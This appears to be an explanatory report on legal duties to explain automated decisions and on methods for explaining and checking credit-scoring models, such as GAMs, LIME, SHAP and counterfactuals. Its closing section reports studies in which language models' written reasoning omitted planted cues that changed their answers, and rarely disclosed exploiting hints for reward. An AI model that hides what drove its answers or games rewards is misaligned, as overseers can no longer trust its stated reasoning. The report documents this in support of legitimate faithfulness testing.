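| Applicant after a fully automated refusal | An intelligible account of how the system used their data to reach the result | On request, normally within a month; general information in advance | GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 and 22; applicable |
| Applicant for consumer credit, with or without a reviewer | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to respond, and a review | On request | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8); applicable since 20 November 2026 through national law |
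| Any decision subject of an Annex III system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no stated deadline | AI Act, Article 86; formally applicable, practical effect doubtful until 2 December 2027 |
| Reviewer | The system's limits, help with interpreting outputs, and the means to overrule them | Before and during use | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14; from 2 December 2027 |
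| Data protection authority or court | The information needed to check the decision, including claimed trade secrets | On demand or during a dispute | GDPR; applicable |
| Equality or other fundamental-rights body | Documentation that the AI Act requires | On request, where its work requires it | AI Act, Article 77; applicable, but many documents are not due until December 2027 |

### The United Kingdom and the United States

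The United Kingdom relaxed its rule on automated decisions on 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions automatically without one of the EU's three justifications, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must still inform the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. People can still ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". British courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment when interpreting those words, but don't have to follow it.

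American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply whether a loan officer or a computer refused the application, which avoids the complaint that explanation requirements hold machines to a higher standard than people. The lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send its decision, and a refusal must include either the specific reasons or a notice that the applicant can request them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Telling applicants that they did not reach the qualifying score is not enough. If the lender used a credit bureau's score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

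California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that use automated technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions. The state approved the rules in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, these businesses will have to notify people before using the technology and, on request, explain how it used their data and what the outcome was. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules will probably affect employers more than banks.

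Colorado has passed an Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and its Department of Law issued an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed on that draft. Thornhill wants the rules to require the actual reason for a decision and not just the type of data behind it. A rejected job applicant who is told that the file showed four months of relevant experience, when the job required twelve, can check whether the four is correct, but has nothing to investigate if told only that the employer considered "employment information". The department had not adopted this proposal when Thornhill published the summary in November.

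### A duty separate from accuracy and fairness

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped both practices and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

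Neither ground depends on whether the drivers deserved to be suspended. Uber would have had to inform drivers about the automation even if every suspended driver had committed fraud. The fine is only indirect evidence about explanations, because the authority penalised Uber for omitting general information about the system and did not assess the quality of the reasons given to individual drivers.

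Other laws make the same separation. The AI Act covers accuracy in Article 15 and transparency in Article 13. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in one provision and requires reasons in another, so a lender that treats every group equally but explains nothing still breaks the law. The GDPR has no exemption for sufficiently accurate systems. In this sense, legislators have treated explainability as irreplaceable, at least for the decisions these laws cover. They have been much less specific about how good an explanation must be.

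### How much the law leaves open

None of these laws provides a measure for the key terms "meaningful", "clear" and "sufficiently transparent". *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) describes continuing disagreement among lawyers and policy experts over what kind of explanation the GDPR and the AI Act require and what purpose it should serve.

The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment does not specify which change in the data a company should mention, so the lender could choose to tell applicants that a higher income would have changed the decision and never reveal the postcode rule.

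American law is more precise about choosing reasons and still allows different answers. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts two ways of finding the main reasons behind a low score. The lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose the refused applicant's points compare with the two averages as follows:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
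|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Open loans | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Postcode | −4 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The applicant falls furthest behind people who barely passed on postcode, by 3.5 points, and is only 1 point behind them on income. When the comparison is with all applicants, the largest gap is on income, at 3 points, followed by postcode at 2.5. The lender could use either method. It also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it could give "place of residence" as a reason without disclosing that it flags certain postcodes.

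Technical standards could eventually settle some of these questions in the EU. Authorities presume that a company meets a requirement of the AI Act if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, which is one that European standards bodies wrote at the Commission's request and the EU has listed in its Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so there is no harmonised standard yet for transparency or human oversight. BEUC has also asked for official guidelines on Article 86.

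The clearest legal requirement is that the reasons must be true. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires a company to explain the principles it actually applied, and Regulation B requires a lender to give the factors it actually considered. But neither prescribes a test for checking whether the reasons are true when the model is too complex to read. If the lender's letter gives the open loan as the reason for a refusal that the postcode caused, it breaks both rules, but no one could tell from the letter alone.

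## Choosing an interpretable model, an added explanation or a smaller role for the system

Anyone can check a refusal letter against the lender's three original rules by adding up the points, which isn't possible with the neural network. How hard it is to give true reasons therefore depends on a choice the lender makes before it refuses anyone. It can use a model that people can read, keep the network and add a post-hoc explanation, or keep the network but give it a job in which its outputs don't need explaining.

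### Models that people can read

The lender's rules are a points system. A short decision tree instead checks a few conditions in order, such as whether the applicant earns at least €3,000 and then whether they have more than one open loan. The answers determine the result, so listing them explains it.

Both kinds of model are rather crude. The points system, for instance, treats an extra €1,000 a month as worth the same to someone on €2,000 as to someone on €20,000. A generalised additive model (GAM) avoids this by learning a separate curve for each input and adding up the results:

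log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(open loans) + f₃(postcode)

Here p is the estimated probability that the applicant repays, β₀ is a fixed starting value, and each f is a curve that one can draw on paper. The income curve might climb steeply up to €4,000 and then flatten out. The left-hand side converts between the sum and a probability, so a sum of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of inputs, since an open loan may matter less for a high earner.

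The best-known recent GAM is Microsoft Research's explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small decision trees. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that an EBM's prediction is the sum of the contributions, so the explanation of a single decision is exact.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) started much of the current debate by arguing that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm, and that developers should build interpretable models in the first place. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues recommend interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible" and argue that using them generally doesn't reduce accuracy. If that is true, London's argument for putting accuracy before explainability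 is much weaker, because developers generally don't have to choose between the two.

### What readability costs in accuracy

The OECD essay *What explainable AI is, why it matters and how we can achieve* assumes a trade-off between performance and interpretability but gives no data. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off on two public datasets in *It's Just Not That Simple*. One covers 1,044 Portuguese students, and the task is to predict who will fail so that they can get tutoring. The other covers 21,613 house sales in King County, Washington, and the task is to pick out expensive houses for tax inspection.

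The best opaque model was right in 89% of cases on both datasets and the best interpretable model in 88%, while a dummy baseline model scored 77% and 75%. But the school can tutor only a quarter of its students, and the tax office can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so accuracy in the top-ranked quarter matters more. For the students, the best models of both kinds were right in 77% of these cases. For the houses, the opaque model was right in 85% and the interpretable one in 78%, so an office using the interpretable model would waste 7 more inspections in every 100. A lender with money for a fixed number of loans should likewise compare models on the applicants it would approve.

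Most newer comparisons use a measure called AUC. For a lender, AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen applicant who repays above a randomly chosen applicant who defaults. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets and rated them as one rates chess players, by how often each beats the others. After tuning, the EBM had a rating of 1236. CatBoost, an opaque model that adds up a large number of decision trees, had 1475. A gap of that size means that CatBoost should win on about four datasets in five, though it doesn't show by how much. On three of the datasets about consumer credit, the margins were small:

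| AUC after tuning | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| German credit data | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Credit card defaults | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |

On the German data, the EBM's shortfall of 0.013 is smaller than the variation between test runs. Logistic regression, the model most similar to the lender's points system, does clearly worse on credit card defaults, so a lender that insists on the simplest kind of model may lose more predictive performance than one that uses an EBM.

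The gap can be larger on other datasets. On one about coupons that drivers receive in their cars, the EBM reached 0.807 and CatBoost 0.843. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) explains that additive models lose accuracy when the effect of an input depends on several others at once. Letting the curve for an input differ between groups of cases can partly remedy this. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), this method closed about a third of the gap between plain additive models and XGBoost, another opaque model built from trees.

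*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven generalised additive models (GAMs) with seven common models on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (systematic review, 2025) found that neural networks tended to do better than GAMs on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, but that this advantage had shrunk over time.

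So Rudin seems roughly right about data that fit in a table, like the lender's. The loss of accuracy is usually small for such data, but it isn't always zero and is hard to predict. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, it found no stable ranking of the methods, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best.

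The lender therefore has to try several models on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, then moving to GAMs and more complex models, and measuring how much each step improves performance. An assessor can ask to see those results. If the network beats an EBM by only 0.002, the lender can hardly justify using it.

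### Models that are readable only in name

An EBM can have so many components that nobody will read them all. On the 40 datasets in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM did about as well as two leading opaque models, but on the real-world datasets it had 2,278 components on average. Two compact models with no more than 140 components had an average AUC 0.006 to 0.014 lower. A fair estimate of the performance lost to readability should use models like these, which someone could plausibly check.

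Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the shapes EBMs learn are often too irregular for an expert to compare with what they know about the subject. If the lender's income curve dipped between €3,100 and €3,200, for example, staff could see the dip but could not tell whether it was real. Koike's alternative gives each pair of inputs a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 such shapes, it was about as accurate as standard GAMs on six datasets.

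People may also fail to understand a simple model. Bell and colleagues recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate, and showed each one opaque and one interpretable model. The participants had to predict a model's output for a given case and name the input that mattered most overall. They did no better with interpretable models and found them more confusing. When they saw a tree diagram, they often named the input at the top, even if another input mattered more.

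This result doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally explainable. All participants received a list of how important each input was, and some misunderstood the question about the most important one. More importantly, predicting roughly what a model will do is different from finding out why it refused a particular person. A clerk with the lender's points table can work out the reason, even if the table is confusing at first. But applicants may not understand the table, so the lender still has to test its letters on them.

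### Adding an explanation with LIME

If an opaque model is more accurate, the lender may prefer to keep it and explain its outputs afterwards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) supports this choice. Its opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a GAM, so it ranked 17 more pairs correctly in every 1,000. A predictor derived from the explanations alone performed nearly as well as the opaque model. This suggests that the lender can keep the accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown. However, the result is an aggregate over many cases, so the lender would still need to test whether the explanation for a given applicant is true.

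Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced one of the most common methods, LIME, in 2016. It explains a single output by imitating the model in the neighbourhood of that case:

1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file, for instance with a slightly higher income or one more loan.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its score.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most similar to the real file.
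4. Fit a simple weighted sum that reproduces the scores as closely as possible.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. LIME only needs to run the model, so it works on almost any kind of model. It should recover the true weights of 2, −3 and −4 when applied to the lender's original rules, because those rules are already a weighted sum.

A neural network has no such true values, and the result depends on which copies count as similar. Suppose the network deducts 3 points from anyone with open loans, however many they have. For the applicant with one loan, if LIME used only copies with no loan or one loan, it would estimate that each loan lowers the score by 3 points. If it also used copies with two and three loans and weighted all the copies equally, the estimate would be only 0.9 points per loan. Someone has to choose the size of the neighbourhood, and the applicant is unlikely to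 hear about that choice.

Software errors can do more damage. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* reports that reading the wrong entry in LIME's output, which was the obvious one to read, reversed every explanation, so that inputs that raised the score appeared to lower it. To guard against this, the developers now run LIME on a model in which a certain input always raises the score, and check that LIME gives that input a positive weight. The lender could run the same check using income in its original rules.

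### Dividing up the score with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the method divides up the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. A popular set of tools for this, SHAP, dates from a 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

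where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The value v(S) is the average score if the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have those of other people. The last bracket is therefore how much the average changes when one also learns the applicant's value for i. The fraction makes every order of learning the values count equally.

Suppose that this year's applicants earn €3,500 a month on average, have 0.5 open loans, and live in a flagged postcode in 20% of cases. Under the original rules their average score is

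2 × 3.5 − 3 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.2 = 4.7

The refused applicant scored −1, so the method has to account for a difference of −5.7. It does this by filling in the applicant's values one at a time:

| Known about the applicant | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | |
| Income of €3,000 | 3.7 | −1 |
| Also one open loan | 2.2 | −1.5 |
| Also a flagged postcode | −1 | −3.2 |

The Shapley value is the average contribution over all six possible orders. Here every order gives the same contributions, because the rules just add up points.

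When inputs interact, the effect attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose the network deducts 4 points only from people who have both an open loan and a flagged postcode, and the applicant, who has both, is compared with someone who has neither. Adding the loan first leaves the score unchanged, so the whole −4 is attributed to the postcode. Adding the postcode first attributes it to the loan. The Shapley value averages the two orders and assigns −2 to each, although neither alone would have lowered the score.

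The contributions also depend on the comparison group. The applicant's income added 6 points to the score but has a contribution of −1, because people in the comparison group earn more on average. With the all-applicant averages from the Regulation B example, the contributions would be −3 for income, −1 for loans and −2.5 for postcode. Income would then be the main reason for the refusal, even though the applicant, the rules and the score are the same. An assessor should ask which group the lender uses and why.

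The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs form 8 groups and 30 form more than a billion, so software usually works with a sample of them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that the values can be calculated exactly and efficiently for models built from decision trees. If the lender insists on an opaque model, this is a reason to prefer a tree-based one to a neural network. The lender may not have to give up any accuracy, since Erickson and colleagues found that tree-based models still performed strongly on data in tables, although the best neural networks had caught up with them.

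Correlated inputs cause another problem, because mixing one person's values with another's can produce unrealistic applicants. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* estimates that its explanation-based predictors typically lose 1% to 2% of R², the share of the variation they capture, because of this dependence between inputs.

### Searching for a change that would have helped

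*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani et al., 2025) describes a common misunderstanding between engineers and the people who use their models. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential inputs and think they have explained the model, while the users want to know what would happen if an input changed. They can't learn this from the list. In the loan example, the open loan has a contribution of −1.5, but paying it off would not have changed the decision.

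A counterfactual search answers the users' question directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017. The program looks for the file x′ that is closest to the applicant's file x and gets a different decision:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 3

With three simple rules, a person can find the answers by hand. Two of them are single changes, an income of €5,000 a month or an unflagged postcode, each of which raises the score to exactly 3. Paying off the loan and earning €3,500 also works, since the score is then 7 − 4 = 3. For a network with dozens of inputs, the program has to search by trial and error and may miss the closest answer.

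Which change is "closest" depends on how the lender measures distance, so somebody there has to decide whether moving house is a bigger change than earning another €2,000. The lender may also restrict the search to things applicants can reasonably change. That makes the advice more practical, but if the search leaves out postcodes, no letter will ever mention the postcode rule, which is the one applicants would most like to challenge. An assessor should therefore check which inputs the program can change.

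Counterfactuals have a clear advantage over LIME and SHAP because anyone with access to the model can confirm a counterfactual by entering the changed file and looking at the result. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. But a counterfactual is confirmed only for the model tested. If the lender retrains the network next month, an applicant who has found a better-paid job may be refused again.

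### Giving the system a smaller role

Buijsman proposes letting opaque systems help with a decision only if people can explain the decision without them. This would avoid both the loss of accuracy and the doubts about post-hoc explanations. Buijsman supports the proposal with three existing designs, but in each of them the person's reasons may not be independent of the system.

Zhang and colleagues developed a system in 2024 for patients who may have sepsis. According to Buijsman, it suggests possible explanations and the tests that would reduce the uncertainty, but leaves doctors to make the diagnosis from the results. Those results mean the same thing whoever suggested the tests, so the doctors can explain the diagnosis truthfully. But the system influences which results they have. If it fails to suggest an important blood test, the patient may get an accurate account of the diagnosis and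 never learn why nobody ran that test. Doctors can only make up for this if they remain good at choosing tests themselves, which Buijsman acknowledges is an assumption.

Systems that read documents influence the evidence in a similar way. Leonelli points out that a decision tree can't replace a large language model, so Rudin's advice is of little use to an agency that needs software to read letters and payslips. Leonelli would have the language model only extract facts, such as a person's income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts can inspect, would then do the reasoning. This design is not yet a working product, and Leonelli considers the step from text to variables its most uncertain part. If the language model read €3,000 as €300, the result would be wrong even though experts could follow the reasoning. A letter to the applicant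 listing the extracted facts would at least let them notice the error.

Buijsman's second example is a Swedish study of breast cancer screening that Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023. Normally two radiologists examine each image. In the study's new arrangement, one radiologist and an AI system examined each image independently, and if either flagged a possible cancer, the woman went to hospital for more tests. Buijsman reports a large gain in efficiency and better detection. The study's title calls it a non-inferiority study, a design mainly meant to show that a new method isn't meaningfully worse, so the case for replacing one radiologist with AI doesn't depend on better detection.

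In this arrangement, the system's result doesn't influence the radiologist's judgment, and the final diagnosis doesn't depend on the system either, so the diagnosis can be explained. But if only the system flags an image, nobody can tell the woman why she has to come in. Buijsman accepts that recalling her is itself a high-stakes decision, since false alarms can have serious consequences.

The closest example to lending is a health insurer that Zerilli and colleagues described in 2019. A system scores each claim, and the insurer automatically pays those that score high enough, apart from regular checks. An employee examines the rest without the system's help and pays a sizeable share of them. Only people refuse claims, so every refused customer can get a person's reasons. The lender could do the same by letting its network approve applications and having staff apply the three original rules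 to the rest.

Even then, the network would affect who gets refused. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, and 100 in each would fail the original rules. The network automatically approves 800 applications from the first district and 400 from the second, and within each district it approves the same share of failing applications as of passing ones. Staff apply the rules to the remaining files and refuse 20 people in the first district and 60 in the second. All 60 can get a correct explanation of their score, but they wouldn't learn from it that 80 people in the first district who would also have failed the rules got loans because the network approved them without staff review. To explain that difference, the lender would have to explain the network.

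Staff who use their own judgment, as those at the insurer do, may also be stricter because they suspect that every file they receive got a low score. Buijsman says the insurer presents these files as complicated cases that need human attention, but employees may work out how the files are sorted. Having other employees judge the same files would reveal this strictness too, as long as someone mixes in files that the system would have approved.

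## Checking that an explanation is true to the system

European and American law both require a lender to give the reasons that actually led to a refusal, but neither specifies how to check them. If the lender keeps its neural network and adds a post-hoc explanation, a second program supplies the reasons, and an assessor has to check whether they match what the network does. Researchers call this match faithfulness.

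### Why a convincing explanation can be false

Suppose the network refuses an applicant because of their postcode, but the letter gives their open loan as the reason. The applicant does have an open loan, and lenders are known to dislike debt, so neither the applicant nor the branch manager has reason to doubt the letter. People tend to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe, which is a poor way to judge a network that may have learned something unexpected.

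Developers of explanation methods have relied on similar impressions. Mattioli and colleagues looked at how the inventors of several well-known methods justified them. Most of the original experiments on layer-wise relevance propagation, which marks the parts of an image that supposedly led to a classification, were meant to show that its pictures looked good. But if a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a picture that highlights the cow will look better than the correct one, which highlights the grass.

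A faithful explanation can also be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an explanation that only repeats the output. "We refused your application because it was unsuccessful" is faithful but gives the applicant no new information.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces one input with a typical value, runs the model again and records how far the score moves. The inputs that the explanation ranks highest should move it the most. The lender's refused applicant scored −1 under the original rules. With this year's averages of €3,500 a month, 0.5 open loans and a flagged postcode in 20% of cases, the test gives these results:

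| Input set to its average | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 1 |
| Open loans | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Postcode | 2.2 | 3.2 |

An explanation that ranks income first fails the test, because income changes the score by 1 point and the postcode changes it by 3.2. A letter that gives the open loan as the reason also fails.

No real applicant has half a loan or a postcode that is 20% flagged, so for a network it is safer to substitute real applicants' values one at a time and average the resulting scores. If one applicant in five has a flagged postcode, the refused applicant would score 3 with each of the four unflagged postcodes and −1 with the flagged one, which again averages 2.2.

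The test result, like Shapley values, depends on the comparison group. An explanation that ranks income first would pass against the all-applicant averages from the Regulation B example. An assessor should choose the comparison group before the test. Otherwise the lender can look for a group that makes its letters pass.

Deleting one input at a time can also miss a reason entirely. Suppose the network deducts 4 points from anyone who has an open loan or a flagged postcode, but never deducts them twice. If an applicant has both, removing either one changes nothing, because the other still triggers the deduction. The score rises by 4 points only if the assessor removes both. Testing pairs of inputs would reveal this deduction, but 30 inputs form 435 pairs, and the test could still miss a deduction that any one of three inputs can trigger.

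### Stability, agreement and randomisation

Other checks can expose a bad explanation, though none of them can confirm a good one.

The simplest check is to change the file slightly and see whether the explanation changes. Leonelli, citing a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, notes that almost identical inputs can get dramatically different explanations even when the model's output stays the same. If an extra €10 a month hardly affects the score but the main reason in the letter switches from postcode to income, at least one of the two letters is suspect. The assessor should first rule out that the two reasons were nearly tied, or that the model has a real threshold at that income. Passing this check is weak evidence that the explanations are true, because a program that gave the open loan as the main reason in every letter would also pass.

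The assessor can also explain the same decision with several methods. In the literature that Günther and colleagues review, different methods tend to give widely different results. Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, the network deducted 4 points only when an open loan and a flagged postcode occurred together. Each had a Shapley value of −2, yet clearing either one would restore all 4 points. Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The disagreement matters more if one method gives the postcode as the main reason and another gives income, since the lender could then send whichever letter it preferred. Agreement is only mildly reassuring, because methods that use the same comparison group can make the same mistake.

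In a randomisation check, the assessor replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and runs the explanation program again. This erases everything the network learned from past loans, so if the explanations look much the same as before, they can't have depended on what it learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) made this check well known. It would catch the program that always gives the open loan as the reason, and also Günther and colleagues' example of an "explanation" that just reports the largest number in the file. The assessor needs access to the weights, or a vendor willing to randomise them.

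### What feature attributions cannot guarantee

Even an attribution that passes these checks may not tell applicants what they want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2024, proved a limit that applies to SHAP and to Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

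- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score.
- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the contribution it would have got alone.

Suppose someone sees only the SHAP value for income and has to say whether a small pay rise would help or hurt the applicant. The theorem compares how often a way of deciding is guaranteed to be right, whichever model lies behind the value:

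guaranteed success rate if a rise helps + guaranteed success rate if a rise hurts ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the SHAP value is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

Two models can give the same SHAP value for an applicant's income even if a raise would increase the applicant's score under one and lower it under the other. Suppose the applicant earns €3,000 a month, while half of the comparison group earns €2,000 and the other half €5,000. The original rules give the applicant 6 points for income and the two halves of the group 4 and 10, which average 7, so the SHAP value is −1. A network that gives the same points at those three incomes also produces a SHAP value of −1. But if its points dip just above €3,000, so that someone on €3,100 gets 5.8 points instead of 6.2, a €100 raise would lower the applicant's score.

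The deletion test would not distinguish these two models either, because it uses the same three incomes. It can confirm that the applicant's income counted against them compared with other people's. To find out what a €100 rise would do, someone has to enter an income of €3,100.

The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the comparison group falls outside the range in question. Second, the type of model is flexible enough to behave either way near the applicant and vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but a points system with fixed weights does not, so SHAP remains reliable for the original rules.

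A worst-case guarantee is weak evidence about typical cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight public datasets, including one about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was especially sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the case being explained sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. The explanation-based predictors in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* did better, but their task was only to reproduce a model's outputs on average.

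Researchers do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. A criterion can have a Shapley value of zero and still affect the result, because effects in different directions can cancel out.

Their remedy is to ask the model directly, many times. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether income matters at all between €3,000 and €5,000, and cares about any change of at least 0.5 points. If the score can change by at most 2 points per €1,000, a change that large must leave a trace over a stretch of about €500, a quarter of the range. Each randomly chosen income then has a 25% chance of revealing it. In general, with n tries, the chance of finding an effect of size ε is

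1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change and δ is the width of the range. Here ten tries give 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The cost rises steeply if the assessor wants to vary several inputs together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar test of ten inputs at once needs about 20,000 runs, which is still feasible for a model that scores a file in a fraction of a second.

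### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether someone who receives an explanation learns anything about how the model treats other cases. Suppose an applicant receives a score and an explanation. F_predict is the set of all models of a certain type that would give the applicant that score, and F_explain is the subset that would also produce that explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other applicants, there is some chance that the models in F_explain could give fewer combinations of scores than the models in F_predict.

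Whether it is shorter depends on what the reader already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient: how the score responds to a tiny change | Smooth functions in general | Functions whose slope is limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP values | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a known depth |
| Anchor: a rule such as "income below €3,200" that usually gives the same decision | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees up to a known depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
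| Counterfactual that a search happened to find | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees up to a known depth |
| Counterfactual that is provably the closest | None of these | All of these |

If a lender's letter says "you would have got the loan with an income of €5,000", the applicant learns only what happens at €5,000. A sufficiently irregular network could still produce a refusal for the same person at €5,010. If the letter also gave the new score, say 4, and the lender could show that the score never changes by more than 2 points per €1,000, the applicant would know that any income from €4,500 to €5,500 reaches the threshold of 3. If the lender could prove that changing the income to €5,000 was the smallest change that would succeed, the applicant would know that every smaller change would fail. The search programs that lenders use don't usually provide such a proof.

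More letters would not solve the problem, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. A sufficiently flexible model can match each explanation in a tiny region and behave differently everywhere around it. The results even hold for SHAP applied to additive models built from trees of unlimited depth. In such a model, the SHAP value for income correctly gives the height of the income curve at the applicant's income, relative to the average, but the curve could jump at the next euro. A lender with an additive model should publish the curves themselves.

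These theorems cover tabular data and exactly calculated explanations, and they assume that inputs can take any value in a continuous range. They also apply a strict standard, because they concern what a reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing post-hoc explanations with information about how complex or stable the model is, and do not conclude that the explanations are useless. The assessor can ask for this information, such as a maximum tree depth or a proven limit on how quickly the score can change.

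### Planting a cue in a language model's input

A language model can write out its reasons in fluent sentences, which makes the danger of a convincing but false explanation greater. Many current models produce a long passage of reasoning before the final answer. To find out whether that passage mentions what influenced the answer, a tester can plant an influence and look for it:

1. Give the model an application and record its recommendation, say "approve".
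2. Give it the same application with an added cue, such as "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this one".
3. See whether the recommendation changes to the one that the cue suggests.
4. If it does, check whether the reasoning mentions the manager's opinion.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by the cue whose reasoning acknowledges it. An influenced answer counts as unfaithful if the model writes only that the applicant's debts are too high.

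*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this test to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues. They either gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always in the same position, or suggested an answer and attributed it to an expert. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their written reasoning did not mention the cause.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, applied the test to models trained to reason at length. As Young reports, the study added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful explanations were longer than faithful ones, so detail does not show that an explanation is complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates only modestly before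 they levelled off. When training led the models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

### What newer models disclose

Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across 41,832 runs on 498 questions, a cue changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently more faithful.

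Models acknowledged some kinds of cue much more often than others. They acknowledged the cue in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, in 53.9% when it was a professor's opinion, and in only 35.5% when it was a statement that the model had given the same answer before. This is a problem for lenders, because their files are more likely to contain a manager's opinion or an earlier decision, which resemble the cues that models acknowledged less often.

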